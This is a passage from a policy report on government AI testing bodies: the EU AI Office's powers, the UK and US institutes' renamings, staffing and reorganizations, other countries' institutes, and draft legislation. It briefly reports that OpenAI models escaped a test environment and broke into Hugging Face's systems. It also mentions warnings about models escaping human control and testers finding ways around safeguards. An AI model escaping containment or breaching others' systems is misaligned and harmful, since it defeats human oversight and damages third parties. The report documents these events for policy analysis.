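Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN contract and announced its selection on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Over three years the group will hold workshops on how an attacker might use AI, turn the resulting scenarios into tests, and run those tests on frontier models.

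The contract was worth about €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety organizations to bid. That is about €600,000 a year shared among six organizations, enough for a small team but not a large testing program. The money might go further because some of the work already exists. One of the six, SecureBio (2026), had previously won a contract to build biological evaluations for the US center.

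Contractors let the office use people it could not hire, including people who are not EU citizens. But its own staff need to know enough to judge the contractors' work. Some contractors also have views on how the office should behave. SaferAI, a member of the CBRN group, helped organize a public letter in July 2026 that urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". A company that disputed a test result could cite the letter, although the letter does not make SaferAI's technical work unreliable.

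The AI Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can formally warn the office about a model. The office can also appoint panel members to evaluate models. The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began, so it had little time to prepare.

### Ready for enforcement?

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the Commission can take through the AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. Finally, it can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,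 whichever is higher.

Neither the British nor the American testers have anything like this. Before August, the EU also depended on goodwill. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in the spring of 2026, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Virkkunen told the Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the powers took effect.

The office used the first step within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the office asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries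 of their training data.

The dates below show how long the EU took from founding an office to being able to demand a model for testing.

| Step | Date | Days since the founding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | 24 January 2024 | 0 |
| Planned start of work | 16 June 2024 | 144 |
| Deadline for outside testers to bid | 25 August 2025 | 579 |
| CBRN testers announced | 2 February 2026 | 740 |
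| Power to demand access to models | 2 August 2026 | 921 |
| First formal requests for information | 24 or 29 August 2026 | 943 or 948 |

The EU's office is the clearest case of a gap between announcing a body and being able to test frontier models. The British task force was testing an unreleased model within 287 days of its first funding. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU staff spent much of this time preparing guidelines and working with companies on a code of practice, which the British testers did not have to do. But the founding decision listed developing tools for evaluating models as the office's first task under the Act, and two years later the Commission was only just choosing outsiders to build some of them.

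The office was better prepared to read documents than to verify their contents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices. The same month, three campaign groups warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties relied on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a developer had used or how a model had scored on a test.

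The law also has gaps that more staff would not fill. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the incident, according to a New York Times report summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

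The office's staffing needs depend on how it chooses its targets. Pour Demain, one of the three campaign groups, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole office had in 2026. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet's plan seems better for the next year or two, because only a handful of companies build such models and the extra staff will not arrive before 2027. It would leave little time for smaller developers, whose models are weaker but less carefully protected.

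Supporters of the EU's approach can argue that staff are easier to add than powers. The Commission can hire more testers in 2027 without a new law, whereas Britain would have to pass one before its testers could demand a model. A legal deadline also gave the Commission a reason to keep recruiting. But if the office starts requesting models before it has the staff to test them well, developers will learn that they have little to fear from a request, and that may be hard to undo.

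### Eight other countries

Other governments mostly set up a unit in a department or agency, gave the role to a university or research institute, or linked existing bodies in a network.

| Country | Announced and opened | Host or members | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Announced December 2023, opened February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government unit |
| Canada | Announced April 2024, opened November 2024 | Federal innovation department, with outside research partners | Government unit |
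| Australia | Announced November 2025, opening planned for early 2026 | Federal industry department | Government unit |
| Singapore | Designated in May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designated institute |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024, opened November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Designated institute |
| France | Early 2025 | Four existing public bodies | Network |
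| India | Announced January 2025 | Universities and other partners of the government's IndiaAI Mission | Network |
| China | February 2025 | Universities, laboratories and state research institutes | Network |

The budgets other governments published were small by British standards. Canada promised C$50 million over five years in its 2024 federal budget, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Australia promised A$29.9 million.

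Japan's AI safety institute shows how quickly a government can open a unit inside an existing agency. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it in December 2023, and it opened about two months later in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on cybersecurity and technical standards. In September 2024 the institute published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to probe them for weaknesses. The guides were useful to companies, but writing a guide requires fewer resources than running a test, because the writers do not need access to an unreleased model or the computing power to run one.

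In May 2024, Singapore named an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The government had funded the center since 2022 to study technologies that make data and AI systems more trustworthy. The institute therefore started with researchers, offices and a budget, and a university can hire foreign scientists more easily than most ministries can. But the center had not been set up to study frontier models, and a university has less direct access to ministers than a unit in a department does. The government partly made up for the weaker access by having its digital regulator work closely with the center.

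The French government set up a national institute, INESIA, without creating a new legal body. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the work of four organizations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. Each has some of the needed expertise, and none had to wait for a new institute to recruit staff. But each has its own budget and priorities, and INESIA can only coordinate them. If a frontier model arrives a week before its release, someone has to decide at once whose staff will drop their other work to test it, which is easier in a single unit with its own testers.

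China's network also has an unusual role abroad, where its members present it as the Chinese counterpart to other countries' institutes, giving foreign officials someone to talk to. This role does not show that the network tests models for the Chinese government or advises it on releases. China has several leading developers, while most of the other countries in the table have none, so Chinese testers could in principle work with companies at home instead of asking American ones for access.

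An opening date therefore means something different for each type of institute. A designated institute can open on the day it is announced because it already has staff. A government unit can open with a director and a few officials on loan. Neither date shows whether the institute has a model to test or anyone who can test it. Small institutes have partly relied on each other to get both.

### The international network

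The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. France was the first EU country to join in its own right, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, while the AI Office represents the Commission. The members later renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

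At the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released four months earlier. They examined its academic knowledge, how well it worked in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering questions about a text. The test was a pilot for larger exercises.

Singapore then led a second exercise with more countries, in which testers checked two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers also found that when another AI model did the grading, people who spoke the language had to check its judgments. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

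Small institutes probably gained some capacity from this work. A country with a handful of testers could join an exercise it could not have designed alone, learn how more experienced teams ran their tests, and contribute language skills those teams lacked. Britain's institute, for example, cannot easily judge whether a model gives dangerous advice in Telugu.

But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they did not give small institutes practice in pre-deployment testing, the hardest part of the job. Developers arrange that testing with individual governments and have little reason to give the same model to ten institutes, since each additional tester increases the risk of a leak and takes up their engineers' time. A small institute could rely on British or American results if those governments were willing to share them. The American request in September 2026 to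 keep new models from British testers suggests that even a close ally cannot count on such sharing.

Finland and Norway proposed a stronger body, an international organization to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed the proposal, as Uuk reported in October 2026. The EU backed it, and Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among the national institutes. The Trump administration opposed international regulation of AI, so the organization might have to start without the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

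## Renamings, dismissals and reorganizations

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the American center was renamed twice and lost three directors. The British institute was renamed once, changed directors twice and moved to another department. Only the American center lost an important function, the freedom to publish its assessments of AI models. It lost this freedom a year after its first renaming and a few months before its second.

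### The American center in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The US AI Safety Institute had been helping the Commerce Department carry out its duties under that order. The institute stayed open after the revocation because the department had set it up and Congress was funding it.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, resigned after the inauguration, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. She had chaired the international network of institutes, and Ollie Ilott, then the British director, took over as chair in July 2025. NIST lost staff in early 2025 as the new administration cut the federal workforce, though it's unclear how many worked at the institute.

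The institute also seems to have published no model evaluations between December 2024, when it published its joint test of OpenAI's o1, and September 2025, when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Most of that gap came before the renaming.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His list of tasks for the center, which NIST still uses with few changes, kept the evaluations and the voluntary agreements with developers. He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for backdoors in foreign models, and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list left out the standards for authenticating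 AI-generated content that were promised in the 2023 founding announcement.

### The American center in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. Transformer wrote that the removal was partly attributed to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns used to work, but did not name anyone who said so. The motive is less well established than the removal. Chris Fall took over the same month.

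The center then seemed to be gaining influence. On 5 May it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, one day after press reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. Later that month, the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about the agreements, though they appear to remain in place.

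On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told other agencies (the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

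A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

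Later evidence supports the Journal's report. Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). On 24 November, the latest assessment on the center's NIST page was still the July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

But the GLM-5.2 assessment came out more than five weeks after the reported order, so the halt was not total. Officials who want to keep findings about American models secret may see less harm in publishing the weaknesses of Chinese ones. In the autumn the center also helped issue the ten practices for handling AI incidents and released a chemistry test with Scale AI. The Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad.

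The halt drew criticism from within the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let the center publish wherever possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted the agency and the center to work together.

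Fall resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on the record, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and an unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but on 24 November the center's page named no director, and there was no sign elsewhere of an appointment.

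The center's second renaming came in the autumn, under Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence". The order covers the whole executive branch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so any federal body with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name faced the same change.

The change in the center's reporting line was more important. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Their account fits the earlier press report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. A month before the officials spoke, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates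 the government's work on AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better described what the team had always done. The team, he said, studied serious risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud, and its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of his department dealt with.

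The renaming formally narrowed the institute's remit, since DSIT's 2023 paper on the institute had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms it planned to test for. The practical loss was small, because the institute's first published tests had not covered bias.

Kyle also expanded the institute's work, saying it would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and cooperate more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He kept the risk of losing control of AI within the institute's remit, warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

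Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was wary of the closer links with defense. She feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with the companies. Her concern about partnerships also applied to the old institute, which had depended on the same companies for access.

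The next change of director strengthened the impression that the institute was turning toward security. In August 2025, Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI, a job that covered both the institute and the economic opportunities of AI (the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step toward defense and "away from safety".

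The institute's record under Beaumont does not support this claim. In April 2026 it published detailed results on how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack a simulated company, naming both the model and its developer. It also continued to hire. A strategy official who spent two years there saw it grow "from dozens to hundreds of staff", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of her next job, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

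### The institute loses its department

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT. In *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, Markson (2026) reported a ministerial statement of 21 July creating a new central office under the country's most senior civil servant. Under the changes set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published the next day, DSIT's responsibilities went to several departments and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

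The institute is now in the prime minister's office, alongside a new AI Taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's job as using AI to improve public services and help the economy grow. In 2023 DSIT had separated the people testing AI from those promoting it. Burnham brought the two groups back into the same office but kept them as separate bodies. Ilott became the senior civil servant in charge of the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

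During an urgent question in the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko warned that an organization like the institute takes 12 months to get going. He asked for assurances that it would keep its momentum during a transition he considered unnecessary. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, stressed that AI now had a minister who attended Cabinet and that the institute would belong to the prime minister's office (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Her answer shows the institute's importance to ministers but does little to address his concern about delay.

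In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist James Ball (2026) described officials waiting to learn who they worked for, changing offices and getting new email addresses. An unnamed consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October. Responsibility for AI was also more divided than before. The business department took over AI adoption and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator, and it was unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee. But Gavin Freeguard, a former civil servant, listed low morale and constant restructuring among the problems DSIT already had.

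The institute seems to have avoided most of the delay. By 21 August it had a new director, Henry de Zoete, and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, while Beaumont went back to GCHQ (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). It kept testing unreleased models and publishing results that autumn. The US government caused the only known interruption to its access.

Four months is too short to prove Tarassenko wrong, and the move may have caused problems that outsiders can't see. But his warning applies more to a new department, which has to combine teams and settle its budget, than to an existing team that moves as a whole.

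At the end of that September, Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute lost an important link to the prime minister, though she stayed on as its vice-chair and as the AI Taskforce's security adviser.

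### What each event changed

A dash means that there was no known change.

| Event | Name | Remit | Staff | Money | Testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, January 2025: Biden's order revoked | – | Lost duties under the order | – | – | Unknown | No model evaluations known until September |
| US, early 2025: first director leaves, NIST cuts staff | – | – | Director lost, other losses unclear | – | Unknown | As above |
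| US, June 2025: first renaming | CAISI | More focused on security, foreign models and industry | – | – | Continued | Resumed in September |
| US, April 2026: Burns removed | – | – | Director lost | – | – | – |
| US, May 2026: web section deleted | – | – | – | – | Agreements seem to survive | Details of agreements removed |
| US, June 2026: assessments halted | – | Other agencies given classified cyber testing | – | – | Continued, according to unnamed sources | Halted, with one known exception |
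| US, July 2026: Fall resigns | – | – | Director lost | – | – | – |
| US, autumn 2026: second renaming | CAISSI | – | – | – | – | – |
| US, November 2026: White House reporting line, according to unnamed sources | – | – | Some departures | – | Unclear | Assessments still halted |
| UK, February 2025: renaming | "Security" replaces "Safety" | Bias dropped, crime added | Continued to grow | – | – | – |
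| UK, July 2026: move to Cabinet Office | – | – | New director in August | £120 million more promised in October | – | – |

Name changes were a poor guide to how the institutes were doing. None of the three renamings coincided with a known loss of money, testing or publication, and the British institute was growing quickly when it was renamed in early 2025. The American center kept its name between April and July 2026, while it lost directors and stopped publishing most of its assessments.

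The money column is mostly empty because both governments set their budgets separately from these events.

### A retreat from safety, or a label that kept the work alive?

Critics can point to the loss of "safety" from both names within four months, and to both governments distancing their testers from questions of bias or censorship at the same time. Some of Lutnick's tasks, which concern American dominance and burdensome foreign rules, also read like trade policy. A center told to focus on "demonstrable" risks may find it hard to justify tests for dangers that have not yet occurred, such as a model escaping human control, even though early warning would be most useful for those dangers.

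The more generous view is that a new government needed to make the unit its own before it could support it. Trump had revoked the order behind the institute and could probably have closed it too. Under its new name, it continued to test models and signed agreements with three more companies. The administration also asked Congress to more than double the center's budget for 2027, which suggests it did not want to get rid of it. The renaming may have helped the center survive, but nobody can know what would have happened if Lutnick had kept the old name.

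In Britain, the evidence suggests that the institute's name changed more than its work. On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter from its leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell, to Prime Minister Burnham. They warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement, and that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Loss of human control was one of the main worries behind the institute's creation, and its leaders were writing about it 21 months after "Safety" was removed from the name.

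In the US, the first renaming changed the center's priorities but preserved its basic work. The damage in 2026 had other causes. In May the administration was growing more interested in testing, and in June it gave much of that testing to security agencies and made the center's work less public. It appears to have wanted both more testing and more secrecy. A center with "Safety" in its name would probably have faced the same pressure.

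### More influence or less independence?

The case for bringing the center closer to the White House starts with the June order against Mythos and Fable, on which the center's tests had little influence. Transformer traced the order to people who had influence with the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Lutnick, the cabinet member responsible for the center, seems to have had less influence, so a center that could reach the president only through him was badly placed to affect the decision.

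Critics worry about the center's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this area. In the same story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration was hard to trust as an overseer because it was open to outside interests.

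The pressure could also work against a company. If antipathy toward Anthropic helped end Burns's directorship, the center now informally answers to a White House that dislikes one of the developers it tests. Even an honest finding against Anthropic would then look suspicious, and so would a lenient finding about a company the president favors. No one has publicly shown that officials altered a result, but most assessments are secret, so outsiders couldn't tell if they had.

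The developers have not opposed a stronger center. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may sincerely want a competent government tester and also prefer a small voluntary center to a regulator. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, questioned what role the center has left if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire private evaluators.

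Closeness to the head of government does not necessarily stop a testing unit from publishing. Britain's institute sits in the prime minister's office, and its staff have no more legal protection than their American counterparts, but it still publishes findings that people can compare with those of other testers. Its leaders are also acceptable to more than one party. De Zoete, who helped set up the institute under a Conservative government, had advised Conservative ministers and been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). A Labour government hired him as an AI adviser in March 2026, and he was running the institute five months later.

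The November letter shows what such access can achieve. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee, asked the institute to publish it, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to make AI safety the priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham seriously interested, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

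The same episode shows how much the institute's openness depends on the prime minister. The letter supported a campaign Burnham wanted to lead, and the institute is now preparing international standards for him to take to the G20. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as one about a company that had just promised it free computing, would be a much harder test of the institute's independence. Burnham could keep a letter about such a finding private, because no law requires the institute to publish what it tells him.

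## Attempts to put the institutes into law

By early December 2026, neither the British institute nor the American center had a law establishing it. Members of Congress had proposed several, and British governments had been promising or considering legislation since 2024.

A statute can stop a minister or president from unilaterally abolishing a testing body. It can also define the body's mission, authorize its budget, let it hire outside the usual civil service rules, require developers to show it their models, and protect its freedom to publish. Most proposals would do only some of these things.

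In US law, an authorization permits spending up to a certain sum, but Congress still has to appropriate the money in a separate act. Congress can also fund a body it has never authorized. It has funded the center since fiscal year 2024, although FedScoop noted that the center still lacks formal authorization.

### The first American bills

The oldest proposal is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote in 2024. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a new version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk. It would establish the center in law and make it easier for federal agencies to hire technical AI experts. Much of the bill concerns other things, including prize competitions, at least 20 public datasets for AI research, and an alliance with friendly countries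 on technical standards.

In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte argued at a hearing in January 2026 that CAISI should be permanent. He said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should establish the center in law, but he wanted it to concentrate on standards. Obernolte stressed its evaluations of models, which he thought could help regulators of particular industries.

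### What H.R. 9363 would give the center

Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, on 18 June with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The table summarizes the version Obernolte brought to the committee meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

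| What a statute can give | What H.R. 9363 would give |
|---|---|
| Permanence | A legal basis within NIST, for five years |
| Mission | Evaluating American and foreign models, improving their security, supporting voluntary standards |
| Money | Authorization of $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| Hiring | Up to 15 experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements only |
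| Publication | Allowed when the director considers it appropriate |

The bill would expire after five years, so it is less permanent than its supporters suggest. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, it would remain in force through the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029, and expire in late 2031. The center could pay the 15 experts as much as the vice-president earns, which would help it compete for a few senior people but not for a whole team.

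The bill would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it runs on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center's tests had little influence on the June order against Mythos and Fable, so a guaranteed place in such discussions could matter as much as the extra money. But the White House could still ignore the director's advice, or decide informally, as it seems to have done in June.

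The rules on confidentiality favor developers. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and people could not obtain it through freedom of information requests. No American government at any level could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. These rules should make companies more willing to share their models but could limit what the center can publish. It is unclear whether test results count as information that the developer provided. If they do, an American company could block a damaging report on its model, while a Chinese company that had released its model's weights could not. The Commerce Department might also be unable to rely on such results for an order like the one in June.

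Transformer reported that the bill called for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. The committee text says only that the commerce secretary "may" conduct one.

### The attempt to raise the figure to $100 million

Obernolte thought $20 million a year was too little. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that a procedural rule had stopped funding amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. The rule bars a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for the center was $20 million.

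The House Science Committee's record contradicts part of this account. It shows that Obernolte formally offered amendment 74, which would have raised the authorization to $100 million, and withdrew it before a vote. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called the lower figure "insufficient" when he offered the amendment, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know how much the center needed.

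The ceiling may still explain why Obernolte gave up on a higher figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported one but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill", as an amendment that broke the ceiling would have. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew a proposal on repaying loans, probably the center's $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund.

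For 2027, the administration has requested $28 million for the center, more than the bill would authorize. If appropriators treated the authorization as a limit, the center could get less than the president requested.

### The larger plan and compulsory testing

The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would authorize that sum for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. The center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license private organizations to audit AI models. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer.

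The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Most Democrats found this provision too broad. As a single bill, the draft would also have had to be considered by as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. The part on dangerous models became the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

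None of these bills would give the center a right to see unreleased models. The American AI Security Act would give that right to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

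| Bill | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Introduced in February, no later action known |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by committee in June, no floor vote known |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July, under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November, awaiting action by two committees |

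In September, Obernolte hoped to combine several of the bills and get a full House vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). FedScoop reported that Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million, so Democratic control could help the center get more money. But the partnership behind the bills may not last, because in November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte.

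### British promises

In 2024 Labour planned to give the British institute a statutory basis, and lawyers expected the new government to introduce an AI bill. No bill appeared under Keir Starmer, and there had been no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham, by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Ministers had already become vague about the plan. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government intended to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". In her answer, published by the UK Parliament, she did not say yes or no or mention the institute. Under the approach she described, for example, a health or financial regulator supervises organizations that use AI in its field. This does little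 about a dangerous model that its developer has not yet released.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a similar answer in April 2026. He said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Mythos and Fable episode increased the pressure to legislate. In June a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic had released "the model" anyway. The member asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent dangerous launches, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. It is not clear from the question whether Anthropic had fixed any of the weaknesses before the release.

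In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but his concrete plans concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill covers essential services such as energy and health. Ministers wanted to amend it to help organizations deal with attacks by AI and with AI systems that escape control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans included no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the services that were attacked.

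In November a House of Commons committee asked for much more. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and listed the lack of "statutory powers to access models" among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted the institute to provide technical evidence rather than become a regulator. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and a separate body would have the power to pause training or prohibit a release.

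This division could help the institute stay on good terms with developers, since another body would impose the penalties. Companies would still have some reason to be wary of testers whose findings could lead to a ban. The government would also have to recruit more technical staff, because a regulator needs people who can understand the institute's evidence and answer developers' objections.

At the end of November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In his announcement, published by 10 Downing Street, he promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention putting the institute into law.

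A statute could also make the institute more accountable to Parliament. In a September letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) told the institute's director that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay coincided with the institute's move to the Cabinet Office and a change of director, so it may not have been deliberate. H.R. 9363 would require an annual report to Congress on the American center's budget, goals and staff shortages. A British law could include something similar.

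### Where the law already covers an institute

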